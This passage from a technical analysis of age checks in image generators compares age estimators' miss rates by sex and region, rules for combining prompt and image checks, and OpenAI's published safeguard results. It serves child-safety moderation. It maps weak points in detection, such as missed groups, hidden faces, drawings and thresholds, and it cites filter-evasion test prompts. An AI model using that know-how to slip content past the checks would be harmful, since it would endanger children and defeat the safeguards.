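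Kireev and colleagues describe two kinds of dispute. Sometimes one annotator had overlooked a child in the background, and they corrected the label. In other cases they disagreed about someone's age, and they left out the 63 pictures where they couldn't agree. Leaving these out hardly affects the overall results. If all 63 counted as pictures of children, Amazon Rekognition's TPR would be between 61.8% and 65.4%, depending on how many it flagged, compared with the published 64.1%.

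But the overall TPR is a poor guide to how well a check handles borderline ages. ICCWD's labels record whether a picture shows a child and how many people are in it, but not how old they look, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a check misses people who look 16 or 17. An operator who wants that figure needs a separate test set of people who look between about 15 and 21.

### Adults who look young

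Raising the age threshold above 18 catches more pictures of older teenagers but wrongly blocks more pictures of young adults. In an invented example, a service that allows adult nudity generates 10,000 sexual pictures of people who look 20 and 500 of people who look 17. With a threshold of 18, an estimator whose errors follow the bell curve used earlier misses about 185 of the 500 and wrongly blocks about 2,500 of the 10,000. At a threshold of 25, the rates that NIST measured for cvut_003 give about 26 misses and 8,400 wrongful blocks. The higher threshold stops roughly 160 more pictures of apparent minors but blocks about 5,900 more lawful ones, or 37 for each extra picture it correctly stops.

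There is a good case for accepting these wrongful blocks when the picture is sexual and entirely generated. As with word filters, missing a depicted minor is far more serious than wrongly blocking a picture of an adult, and blocking a generated picture doesn't reject any real adult's work or likeness.

The objection to a high threshold is that it disproportionately blocks pictures of adults with certain body types. Some adults are very short or slight, and some have growth conditions that make them look young all their lives. A service with a high threshold may refuse to show anyone who resembles them in a sexual picture, while freely showing taller and older-looking adults. This treats a normal adult body as suspect. The objection is stronger when an adult uploads a photograph of herself for editing, because the service is then misjudging a real person with an actual age.

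The first argument is stronger for generated sexual images, because one of the two mistakes is much more serious than the other. But the objection holds for checks that treat a single physical trait, such as height or breast size, as a sign of childhood. Cattaneo and colleagues' warning about sexual maturity suggests that such traits are unreliable evidence of age after puberty, so a rule based on them would block images of many adults and still miss mature-looking teenagers. A check should use the overall impression the image gives, as the English legal test does.

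An operator can also reduce the burden on these adults. If a picture narrowly fails the age check, the system can generate another with an older-looking subject instead of refusing the request. The operator should not count a narrow failure against the user's account, since the user may have explicitly asked for an adult. The operator should also measure false blocks separately for pictures of short, slight and young-looking adults, because an average over all adults will mostly reflect people in their thirties and forties, whom the check rarely flags.

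### Errors by sex and region of birth

NIST reported in 2024 that age estimators' error rates were almost always higher for female faces. In one comparison in the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, 22 of 24 algorithms missed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys of the same age. The comparison used immigration-office photographs and a threshold of 25. Yoti 001, for example, missed 9.0% of the girls and 1.2% of the boys. This pattern is especially bad for a child-safety check because the forensic analysts in Kloess and colleagues' 2021 study said that most of the abuse images they see show girls.

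The gaps by region of birth can be even larger. The next table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds that six algorithms missed at the same threshold, for three of the six regions NIST compares.

| Algorithm | Girls, West Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, West Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | <1 | <1 |
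| cvut_003 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 | <1 | <1 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 6 | <1 | <1 |
| Dermalog 002 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 64 | 24 | 12 | 84 | 36 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 9 | 26 | 14 | 10 | 37 | 6 |

cvut_003 has an average miss rate of 5.1%, but it missed one in five girls born in West Africa and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. The margins of error for West African girls are up to five percentage points, too small to explain the gap. The direction of the gap depends on the algorithm. Dermalog 002 did worst on girls from Eastern Europe and about twice as well on girls from West Africa, so an operator can't assume that every product has the same weakness.

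Developers can correct some of these errors. Neurotechnology's first algorithm missed 84% of West African boys and its second missed 10%, but the miss rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. A better average may therefore reflect improvement for only one group. According to Biometric Update, demographic gaps and mean errors were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026, and Innovatrics had reduced its mean error for both men and women from East Africa to below 3.5 years.

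When an estimator overestimates a group's ages, it misses more of the group's minors but wrongly flags fewer of its adults. With a threshold of 25, cvut_003 flagged about 75% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa and 98.5% of 18-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. A single accuracy figure for each group could hide both kinds of error, so checking for equal treatment requires comparing missed minors and wrongly flagged adults separately.

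These results don't show how much of the difference comes from skin colour. NIST uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, and leaves out countries such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States, where large-scale immigration makes birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues decided against the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use to classify skin tone. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and it doesn't measure pigmentation accurately. Skin tone is also hard to recover from a photograph, because the lighting and the camera change how it looks. Most importantly, a neural network can use any feature of a face, including the shape of the nose, jaw or eyelids.

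The shape of the face seems to matter. In *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues tried to assign people to age groups from measurements of their faces in photographs. The method was right for 60.3% of people when they pooled samples from three countries, and for 69.4% in Lithuania, 69.9% in Germany and 80.5% in Italy when they treated each country separately. Facial proportions may change with age differently in different populations. But this was a pilot study, and a statistical model usually fits a small sample more closely than a large mixed one, so some of the improvement may be an artefact.

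Human judges also find age harder to assess in some groups. All five forensic analysts said this about boys and people who weren't White. One suggested this was because most of the images they see show White girls. Uneven training data could affect software in the same way, but it can't fully explain the errors by sex unless the developers of nearly all the algorithms had fewer or worse photographs of girls.

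### Drawings, statues and hidden faces

Age estimators trained on photographs have trouble with drawn faces. Kireev and colleagues cite a study by Szasz and colleagues, who labelled 980 illustrations from children's books with five broad age groups, from infant to senior. Estimators trained on human faces did not work well on these illustrations. The set contains only pictures with faces, so it tests age estimation but not the earlier step of detecting the face.

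Face detection, the first step, also fails on some drawings. Kireev and colleagues found that some of the children Rekognition missed in ICCWD were fictional characters whose faces it hadn't detected, so it gave the default answer of "no child".

Anime probably causes the opposite mistake as well. The forensic analysts named large eyes, a small nose and a round face as signs of a young child, but many anime artists draw adults with these features. A model that learned these signs from photographs would tend to underestimate these characters' ages. People who know the style may rely on other cues, such as a character's relative height or role in the story, but people who don't may make the same mistake as the model, so an operator that tests a check on anime should record how familiar its viewers are with the genre.

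Statues cause a different kind of false block. If a user asks for a fountain with marble cherubs, an accurate age check should detect a child, and a separate nudity check may also flag the picture, though few viewers would call it sexual. The age result is correct, and the mistake comes from treating nudity as sexual content. The forensic analysts don't class a picture of a naked child as indecent unless it has a sexual element.

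People also find it harder to judge age when the face is hidden. The analysts said that pictures cropped to part of the body leave out features they need. For one image in the 2021 study, their estimates differed by 14 years, which Kloess and colleagues attribute to the camera angle. People can partly make up for a missing face by comparing the body with an adult or a chair beside it. A visual question-answering model may be able to do the same, but if nothing in the picture shows scale, it lacks the same evidence a person would.

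Small or poorly lit faces affect some algorithms far more than others. At a threshold of 25, Jumio 000 missed 8.8% of girls aged 14 to 17 in NIST's immigration-office photographs and 42.9% in its lower-quality border photographs. Idemia 001 missed 1.2% and 1.5%, while Neurotechnology 000 missed fewer girls in the border photographs. The two collections show different people, so image quality may not explain all of these differences, but an algorithm's results on clear portraits are evidently a weak guide to its results on poor ones.

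ICCWD includes drawings, statues and partial bodies but doesn't label them as such. An overall TPR on the dataset therefore combines a check's results on clear photographs with its results on everything else. Someone would have to sort the pictures by hand to calculate a rate for drawings alone. An operator whose users mostly ask for anime needs that rate much more than the overall one.

### Generated faces

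A generated person has no date of birth, so a test can only measure whether the estimator agrees with people who look at the picture. The age in the prompt can't be used as the true age because generators don't always follow it.

Results on photographs may not carry over to generated faces. Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark coming soon* reports a warning that an algorithm could produce very different results on AI-generated images, even when they look real to people. One possible reason is skin texture. If a generator gives adults unusually smooth skin, an estimator that relies on lines and pores may underestimate their ages, while human viewers may not.

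Public test sets for this problem are limited. Kireev and colleagues list two collections of generated images among the datasets for detecting minors, one with 188,000 images and one with 10,000. Both contain only images with faces, and researchers built the larger one to test face recognition, not age estimation. The researchers who checked 100 of BLIP-2's age labels by hand came closer to a suitable test, but if those 100 were a random sample of all the labels, only about four would have been for images of apparent minors, and perhaps none for images of people near 18.

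A better test would ask many people about each picture. If a share pᵢ of viewers think that picture i shows a minor, then no classifier that answers yes or no can agree with more than the larger of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. Over n pictures, the highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen viewer is

ceiling = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Suppose viewers are unanimous about 90 pictures and split 60 to 40 on ten others. A classifier can then match at most 96% of their judgments across the whole set and 60% on the ten borderline pictures, so a score of 60% on those ten looks poor but is the best possible. The operator still has to decide whether to block the borderline pictures, and for sexual pictures it has good reason to block even when well under half of viewers see a minor.

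The rule for combining reviewers' answers into a single label also matters, especially when the person depicted looks close to 18. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou studied triple verification, in which three reviewers must agree before an organisation classes an item as CSAM. They describe it as a widely promoted safeguard whose effect on reliability is poorly understood. If 60% of reviewers would say that a picture shows a minor, three independent reviewers will all say so only 22% of the time (0.6³ = 0.216), while at least two of the three will say so 65% of the time. For a clearer picture, on which 98% of reviewers would say "minor", all three will say so 94% of the time and at least two will nearly 100% of the time.

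Requiring three votes protects people from wrongful accusation, but using that rule to label test pictures would mark most borderline teenagers as adults and make a classifier that passes them look accurate. Recording the share of viewers who saw a minor is better than reducing it to a label, but a few viewers aren't enough to measure that share. The margin of error can be about 22 percentage points with 20 viewers and about 10 with 100.

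Choosing the right viewers is harder, because they may share the classifier's errors. NIST could detect that some algorithms overestimate the ages of West African girls because it knew when the girls were born. People in generated pictures have no birth dates, so if viewers overestimate the same group's ages, a classifier that makes the same error will appear accurate. An operator can check for this by first asking the same viewers to judge photographs of real people whose ages it knows, and comparing their errors by sex and region of birth.

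## Combining the two checks

An operator that checks both the prompt and the image gets two results for each request and needs a rule for combining them into one decision. There are four main ways to do this.

- The union rule flags a request if either check flags it. A minor gets through only when both checks fail, but nearly all of each check's false positives remain.
- The both-checks rule flags a request only if the two checks agree. False blocks become rare and misses become common.
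- An adjustable threshold lets the prompt change how strictly the system judges the picture. Someone who looks 22 might pass after a neutral prompt and fail after one that contains an age cue.
- A joint model takes the prompt and the picture together and gives a single verdict.

The table below compares the arrangements that use two separate checks, on an invented service that allows adult nudity. The service generates 500 sexual pictures of people who look 17, 10,000 of people who look 20 and 40,000 of people who look 40 or older. The prompt check flags 60% of the prompts behind the pictures of 17-year-olds and 5% of the other prompts, roughly DeepSeek-V3's rates on captions. With a threshold of 18, the age estimator misses 37% of the 17-year-olds and wrongly flags 25% of the 20-year-olds. With a threshold of 25, it misses 5.1% and wrongly flags 84%. The example assumes that the estimator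 never flags anyone who looks 40 or older and that the two checks make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Apparent minors missed | Adults wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only, threshold 18 | 185 | 2,500 |
| Picture only, threshold 25 | 26 | 8,400 |
| Union rule, threshold 18 | 74 | 4,900 |
| Both-checks rule, threshold 18 | 311 | 125 |
| Threshold 25 after a flagged prompt, otherwise 18 | 89 | 2,800 |

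Raising the age threshold from 18 to 25 only when the prompt is flagged stops 96 more apparent minors and adds about 300 false blocks. Raising it for every picture adds 5,900. The union rule blocks any picture whose prompt contains an age cue, however old the person looks. It misses slightly fewer minors than this adjustable threshold, but it also blocks 2,000 pictures of people who look at least 40.

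The adjustable threshold follows from the odds calculation for word cues. If the two checks err independently, then

odds after both checks = odds before × ratio for the prompt × ratio for the picture

Suppose the odds that a sexual picture shows a minor start at 1 to 100, and the operator would accept 20 false blocks to stop one such picture. The operator should block whenever the odds reach 1 to 20. If the prompt is uninformative, that means blocking when the likelihood ratio from the picture is at least 5. A cue in the prompt with a ratio of 10 lowers this threshold to 0.5, so the system should block even when the person looks slightly more like an adult than a minor.

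Neither Kireev and colleagues nor Creţu and colleagues tested an adjustable threshold, so the case for it rests on arithmetic like this. Both teams tested the union rule, and their results show that assuming the two checks make independent mistakes overstates the benefit of combining them.

### What captions add to an age estimator

On ICCWD, Kireev and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3, which judged whether each caption referred to a child, with Amazon Rekognition's lower-bound age estimates. The caption check found 45.9% of the children and Rekognition found 64.1%. Under the union rule, the two checks together found 75.3%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%.

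The next table shows where the two checks agreed. The researchers report how many children each check found on its own, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| Flagged by | Pictures with a child (%) | Pictures without a child (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Caption check only | 11.2 | 3.1 |
| Rekognition only | 29.4 | 4.9 |
| Neither | 24.7 | 91.8 |

If the two checks missed children independently, the share that both missed would be

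(1 − 0.459) × (1 − 0.641) = 19.4%

The actual share is 24.7%, a difference of about 90 pictures. DeepSeek found 54% of the children that Rekognition also found, but only 31% of those that Rekognition missed, which are the ones the operator most needs the caption check to find.

Kireev and colleagues point out that neither check can find a child whose face is hidden and whose presence the caption doesn't suggest. These two problems probably often occur together. For example, a child who is small and half-hidden at the edge of a street scene is hard for a face detector to find, and the caption writer has little reason to mention them. Older teenagers may cause a similar overlap, since an age estimator can mistake them for adults and captions can call them "athletes" or "fans". Both checks also missed some children because of plain errors. DeepSeek answered no for one caption that mentioned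 a playground, and in another picture Rekognition overestimated the age of a child whose face was visible.

False positives overlap much less. If the errors were independent, both checks would wrongly flag 0.17% of the pictures without a child, and the actual figure is about 0.2%. This is plausible because a caption about a loft "with twins" doesn't affect how old a face looks. The union rule thus has a false positive rate close to the sum of the two checks' rates, while it detects fewer additional children than it would if the checks were independent.

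Even so, adding the caption check is a much better way to find more pictures of children than raising Rekognition's age threshold. The caption check finds 188 more and adds about 260 false positives. Raising the threshold enough to find about 180 more adds about 1,900 false positives.

An operator can also use the caption check to keep false positives down. With Rekognition's midpoint rule, which is less likely to flag a face, the combination found 72.5% of the children at a false positive rate of 5.6%. (The published table labels both combinations as lower-bound, but only the midpoint rule fits these figures.) Rekognition alone with the lower-bound rule found 64.1% at a false positive rate of 5.1%. The combination therefore did better here, finding about 140 more children with about 40 more false positives.

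Under the both-checks rule, the same pair would find only 34.7% of the children, but about 97% of its flags would be correct. In a collection where 1% of pictures show a child, precision would fall to between 50% and 88%. The range is wide because the false positive rate of 0.2% comes from subtracting rounded numbers. Even 50% is far above the union rule's 8.5% in that collection. A rule that misses about two-thirds of the children is unfit for deciding which pictures to show, but it could help an operator prioritize cases for human review.

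### Which text check to add

Creţu and colleagues combined text checks with a stronger image model, LLaVA. They gave LLaVA the picture and the caption and told it that it could consider the caption, which makes it a joint model. They then added separate text checks by the union rule. The table shows the results, in per cent, for these combinations and for those that use Rekognition.

| Combination | ICCWD: TPR | ICCWD: FPR | LAION-Face-2k: TPR | LAION-Face-2k: FPR |
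|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with picture and caption | 89.8 | 13.0 | 85.7 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA + DeepSeek with explanation | 91.7 | 17.5 | 90.7 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA + 556 terms, whole words | 91.5 | 18.5 | 86.1 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA + 556 terms, substrings | 93.9 | 35.0 | 87.3 | 18.1 |
| Rekognition + DeepSeek with explanation | – | – | 92.4 | 13.3 |
| Rekognition + 556 terms, whole words | – | – | 89.0 | 10.9 |
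| Rekognition + 556 terms, substrings | – | – | 89.0 | 20.7 |

Adding the longest word list with substring matching gives the highest detection rate on ICCWD, 93.9%. It finds 69 more children than LLaVA does with the caption, but wrongly flags about 1,800 more pictures, or about 26 per extra child. DeepSeek finds 32 more children and adds about 370 false positives, or about 12 per extra child.

Both additions help less than their results on captions alone suggest. DeepSeek with an explanation found 58.8% of the children in ICCWD, but at most 19% of those that LLaVA missed. LLaVA already uses the caption, so the children it misses are presumably those that captions rarely mention.

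Which text check adds most depends on how people write the text. On ICCWD, whole-word matching did almost as well as DeepSeek, finding three fewer children and producing about 80 more false positives. It takes microseconds, so it seems the better choice there. On LAION-Face-2k, the word list added one child to LLaVA's total, while DeepSeek added 12. An operator should therefore compare the candidates on its own users' prompts.

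There is little reason to use substring matching on LAION-Face-2k either. When each was combined with Rekognition, substring matching found the same share of children as whole-word matching but wrongly flagged about 170 more pictures.

Creţu and colleagues nevertheless chose LLaVA with the substring list to filter both of their training collections. Rekognition with DeepSeek would have found more children in LAION-Face, but they ruled it out because labelling 34 million pictures would have taken too much time and money. Their choice suits training data, where a false positive removes only one picture out of millions. Developers of training sets often accept some false positives to reduce misses. For *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, the developers deleted any picture that at least one of their classifiers flagged as unsafe, which removed 1.19 million candidate images,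 about 1% of the pool at that stage. On a live service, each false positive can block a user's request, and few services could tolerate a rate of 35%.

The choice of image model matters more than any of these additions. A version of LLaVA built on a different language model, Vicuna, found 90.0% of the children in ICCWD from the picture alone, with a false positive rate of 8.0%. DeepSeek and Rekognition together had nearly the same false positive rate, 8.2%, but found only 75.3% of the children. An operator with a weak image check should therefore replace it before spending much effort on the rule for combining it with a text check.

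Captions also added little to the Vicuna version. With the caption included, it found 0.6 percentage points more children, but its false positive rate rose by 2.1 points. If image models keep improving, a text check may contribute less to finding children in ordinary pictures. It could still help with forbidden requests, where the words describe what somebody wants and the picture may be hard to judge.

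### One model for the prompt and the picture

A joint model can weigh the prompt against the picture, which the union rule can't do. If a prompt mentions a school uniform and the picture shows a 70-year-old woman wearing one, the model can conclude that the subject is an adult. If the picture shows someone of uncertain age from behind, the same words can lead the model to conclude that the subject is a minor. An adjustable threshold allows something similar, but the operator has to decide in advance how much each cue should count.

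The evidence for models that combine image and text is mixed. Giving the main version of LLaVA the caption raised its true positive rate on LAION-Face-2k from 80.2% to 85.7% and its false positive rate from 3.0% to 3.9%. It detected 13 more children and produced about 16 more false positives. On ICCWD, it detected 32 more children but produced about 170 more false positives. Captions may have helped more on LAION-Face-2k because LAION captions often name people.

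The wording of the instruction again had a noticeable effect. When Creţu and colleagues told LLaVA that it must, rather than could, take the caption into account, its true positive rate on ICCWD fell from 89.8% to 87.5% and its false positive rate from 13.0% to 10.5%. Both new rates are close to those for the picture alone. Perhaps a model that must use the caption treats one that doesn't mention a child as evidence that the picture doesn't show one. An operator would not want that effect with prompts, because a user can leave out the age on purpose.

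A single combined verdict also hides whether the problem lies in the request or in the picture. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard model for text and image generators that avoids this by giving separate answers:

(verdict on request, verdict on response, category) = G(Q, R, T)

Here Q is the user's request, R is the generator's response and T is a list of categories of harm. If there is no response yet, the model classifies the request alone, so an operator can run the same model before and after generation. When no category fits, the model outputs a suggested name for a new one.

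Joint analysis is most useful when a user uploads a photograph. A holiday snapshot of a child is harmless, and so is an instruction to change somebody's clothes, but the two together may not be. Separate checks could correctly pass both, and no rule for combining their verdicts would then reveal the problem. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT Images 2.5 it analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to detect malicious edits. It also says its safety reasoning model is trained to reason about the intent of the prompt, a phrase missing from its description of the model for Images 2.0.

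### Where to combine age with sexual content

The rule against sexualising minors has two parts, and either check can supply evidence for either part. An operator therefore has to choose the stage at which to put the parts together. Let A mean that a check finds signs of a minor and S that it finds sexual content. If each check makes a complete decision by itself and the union rule joins the decisions, the system flags a request when

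(A in prompt and S in prompt) or (A in picture and S in picture)

If the system pools the evidence first, it flags a request when

(A in prompt or A in picture) and (S in prompt or S in picture)

The two formulas give different results when one check detects only A and the other detects only S. Suppose a prompt asks for a teenager without any sexual wording, and the generator produces a nude figure whose face is turned away. The prompt check detects A but not S, and the picture check detects S but not A. Neither check flags the request on its own, but the pooled rule does.

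The difference could be fairly large, with pooled evidence stopping 73% of violations and separate decisions stopping 65%. These figures are based on the measured rates for finding children in ICCWD and three hypothetical assumptions: 30% of violating prompts contain sexual wording, the image check recognises 95% of sexual pictures, and the checks for sexual content make mistakes independently of each other and of the age checks.

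Pooling signals from the prompt and the image also causes more false blocks. For example, a request for a breastfeeding leaflet may mention a baby, and a nudity detector may flag the breast in the image. On a service that allows both medical drawings and adult content, the operator could send cases like this to a model that assesses the prompt and image together before blocking them.

### OpenAI's test of both layers

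OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) gives combined results for a commercial image generator. The company wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that violate its policies, covering all of them, and generated 3,112 pictures. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus decided whether it was a violation. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating pictures the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught.

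OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system reasons about a request and can search the web before it generates an image. So few images broke the rules in this mode that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
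| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by neither | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures. The prompt layer caught 60 of those, so the two layers together missed 27, less than a third as many as the image layer alone.

The two layers' misses were closer to independent here than on ICCWD. If the misses were fully independent, both layers would miss 2.9% of violating pictures in standard mode and 12.1% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 3.9% and 12.5%. One likely reason is that these prompts asked for something forbidden, so their wording could contain evidence of a violation even when the picture was hard to judge, whereas the ICCWD captions described photographs and often didn't mention the child.

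About the same share of all generated pictures broke the rules and escaped both layers in thinking mode (0.8%) as in standard mode (0.9%), even though the catch rates were lower in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violations in thinking mode to training that makes the model turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. The remaining violations probably come from less obvious prompts, which would explain why the prompt layer caught fewer than half of them. Several of the 464 pictures may come from repeated runs of the same prompt, so the thinking-mode rates are less certain than the number of pictures suggests.

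These figures combine violence, sexual content and every other policy, so they can't show how well either layer judges age. OpenAI says it runs several evaluations for the riskier categories that involve minors, but the card contains no results from them.

Another weakness is that the grader is also a model and may miss some of the same violations that the image layer misses. Those images would not count as violations, so the image layer's catch rate would look higher than it is.

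The card also gives no rate of false blocks. In standard mode, 2,427 of the pictures broke no rule, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the two layers flagged. The card's headline figure of 99.1% safe output doesn't measure false blocks, because a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports rates of both unsafe results and wrong refusals for an earlier image generator, tested on conversations that outside testers wrote to get past the safeguards. With prompt blocking and output blocking, 4.5% of results were unsafe, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9% and wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. The extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the wrong refusals. An operator may reasonably accept that trade to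 block sexual pictures of minors but not to block political cartoons, so it needs both error rates for each policy.

### The results for Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI published different measures for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Each prompt in the new test has one of three outcomes: the generator draws something safe, the safeguards block the request or the picture, or the user would see an unsafe picture. The card covers two models, Sunburst for detailed work and the faster Flare, and uses Images 2.0 as a baseline.

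| Model | All prompts: unsafe picture shown | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 1.09% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Flare | 1.41% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain because none of the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown is statistically significant, overall or for any single policy. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts. If that was the number, the drop from 2.07% to 0.52% is a change from four pictures to one.

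Images 2.0 has a rate of 1.64% here, but its own card reports that 0.9% of generated pictures were violations that escaped both layers. The two cards used different prompts and measures, so neither rate is a fixed property of the system. OpenAI limits the findings to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

The safeguards matter far more for sexual content than for content covered by other policies. Over the whole test, Sunburst drew something safe for 77.0% of the prompts, so the safeguards had to block only 21.9%. For sexual prompts, it drew something safe only 10.4% of the time. The generator evidently produces harmless pictures for most violent or political requests but does so much less often for sexual ones, so a weak prompt or picture check would be more dangerous for sexual content.

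The new measures don't separate the prompt layer from the image layer, so readers can no longer tell how much each contributes, which was the most useful information in the earlier card.

### Time and cost

The clearest advantage of a prompt check is that it can stop an illegal picture from being made. Only the union rule fully keeps this advantage. The both-checks rule and an adjustable threshold can't act on a flagged prompt until the generator has made the picture and the second check has judged it. A sensible compromise is to block before generation when the prompt plainly asks for a sexual picture of a child, and to use weaker cues such as "classroom" only to adjust the judgement of the picture.

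Blocking early also saves computing time, but on most services the saving will be small, because few ordinary prompts break the rules. The cost of running the checks matters more, because the operator pays it on every request. OpenAI says people make more than three billion images a week with its models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sharper Pictures And Faster Editing* (2026). The table takes the speeds and prices that Creţu and colleagues measured and scales them to three billion items a week.

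| Check | Cost for three billion items a week |
|---|---|
| 556 terms, whole words | About a third of one processor's time |
| DeepSeek with explanation | About $130,000 |
| LLaVA on the picture | About 800 graphics processors running continuously |
| Rekognition on the picture | About $3 million |

These costs show why an operator might run a word list on every prompt and save an expensive check for doubtful cases, though they are not OpenAI's costs, since the company runs its own models. At the same scale, each percentage point of false positives is about 30 million pictures a week. Far fewer would be wrongly blocked, because the age check should block a picture only if the content is sexual.

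Waiting time is a separate problem. An operator could hide much of DeepSeek's seven-second delay by starting to generate the image while the text check is still running, but the system would then start generating some images that the check goes on to block.

A check can also act while the generator is still drawing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested this with generators that build a picture in 50 steps. At each step, the generator makes one calculation with the prompt and one without it, and uses the difference to steer the picture. If H is the pattern of activity inside the network at step t, the check uses

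D = H(with the prompt) − H(without the prompt)

The check condenses D into a short list of averages at steps 5, 10 and 15. A simple classifier turns these into a risk score, and if the score is too high, the system stops after step 15. This cuts the time spent on a stopped request by more than 60%. The generator already makes both calculations, so the check adds little work.

Li and colleagues tested detection of nudity and violence, often on prompts that attackers had written to get past filters. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, their check caught 92% to 96% of unsafe requests on average, depending on the generator. Three filters that use only the prompt caught 25% to 43%, though ordinary forbidden requests are presumably easier for them to recognise than prompts designed for evasion.

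The method may not work as well for age. A third of the way through generation, an image may already contain a recognisable nude but not yet the details that separate a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old. The developer would also have to train a separate age detector for every generator it runs. The method might suit a first check for young children, with an age estimator still used on the finished image.

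### What the prompt shows about the user

Only the prompt shows what the user asked for, and the generated image can differ from it. The image can depict a minor when the prompt didn't ask for one, or depict only adults when the prompt asked for a minor. The operator should respond differently to each case.

If a user asks for a nude adult and the generator draws someone who looks 16, the operator must withhold the picture but has no reason to act against the user. If a user explicitly asks for a sexual picture of a child and the generator draws an adult, even a perfect image check will pass the picture, although the request was an attempt to obtain CSAM. A service with no prompt check would miss the attempt, so it couldn't report it or close the account.

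A record of flagged prompts also helps identify users who keep trying, because the prompts can show a pattern over several requests even when no single one is conclusive. The image check classifies each picture separately, so it can't detect repeated attempts.

Prompts are still imperfect evidence of intent. A nurse's prompt for a lecture on puberty can trigger a word filter, and an offender can write a prompt that looks innocent. The union rule, which acts when either check flags a request, is appropriate for withholding an image, since the user loses only one image if the rule is wrong, but not for banning or reporting anyone. Agreement between the two checks is a good reason to put a case at the front of the queue for human review, but an explicit request belongs there too, even if the image passed its check or the system never generated it.

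## How deployed image generators handle age, and who may test them

OpenAI has published test results for the age checks in its video generator, Sora, and in the image generator it added to GPT-4o. Both generators handled an apparent minor differently depending on whether the user had typed a description or uploaded a picture.

### Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18 or its caption refers to a minor. Sora rejected requests to turn an uploaded picture of an apparent minor into a video. It could still make a video from a written request involving a minor, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

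For sexual content, the rule for written requests amounts to

block if s ≥ c₁, when the request involves a minor

block if s ≥ c₀, otherwise

where s is the score that a classifier gives the content for being sexual, and c₁ is lower than c₀. This differs from an adjustable age threshold, which uses the prompt to judge age more strictly. Sora used the detected age to judge sexual content more strictly.

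A mistaken age flag therefore has little effect on most written requests. If the classifier classifies two adults as teenagers, the generator can still produce a video of them having a picnic, though it might refuse to produce a video of them kissing. The same mistake about an uploaded photograph blocks the request, whatever the user wanted to do with the photograph.

The stricter limits on the finished video applied only if the classifier had found a reference to a minor in the text. If a prompt left out age and Sora generated a teenager anyway, the ordinary limits applied, and the remaining protection was the output filters, including one for minors. OpenAI's output classifiers examined two frames per second, or about 40 frames in the longest, 20-second videos. Checking many frames helps when a person's face is visible for only part of the video, but it also creates more chances for a mistake.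 If each frame of a harmless video had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and one flag were enough to block the video, independent errors would block 3.9% of 20-second videos. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors would tend to occur together.

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on nearly 5,000 images. It wanted the classifier to flag realistic children and pass everything else, including cartoon children, because Sora allowed nonsexual drawings of children.

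| Images tested | Number | Classified as a child | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The percentages in the table follow from the counts. The card appears to have swapped the percentages for the two groups of adults.

The classifier found 97.9% of the realistic children with a precision of 81%. Of its 366 wrong flags, 323 were for fictional children, so in most cases it had correctly found a child but failed to treat the picture as fictional. Those flags were wrong under OpenAI's rule but would be correct for a check that has to find any depicted child. Scored that way, the classifier had a precision of 98% but found only 71% of the children, because it passed most of the fictional ones, as OpenAI intended. English law also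 covers sexual images of imaginary children, so an operator using this classifier would need another check for drawings.

OpenAI doesn't report how old the people in the test looked. If most of the children were under ten, the 97.9% would be weak evidence about 17-year-olds. The company warns that age-prediction models may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, which would cause adults to be flagged as minors. NIST's tests also found that ages were overestimated for some groups, which lets minors pass as adults.

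### A more cautious check on photographs

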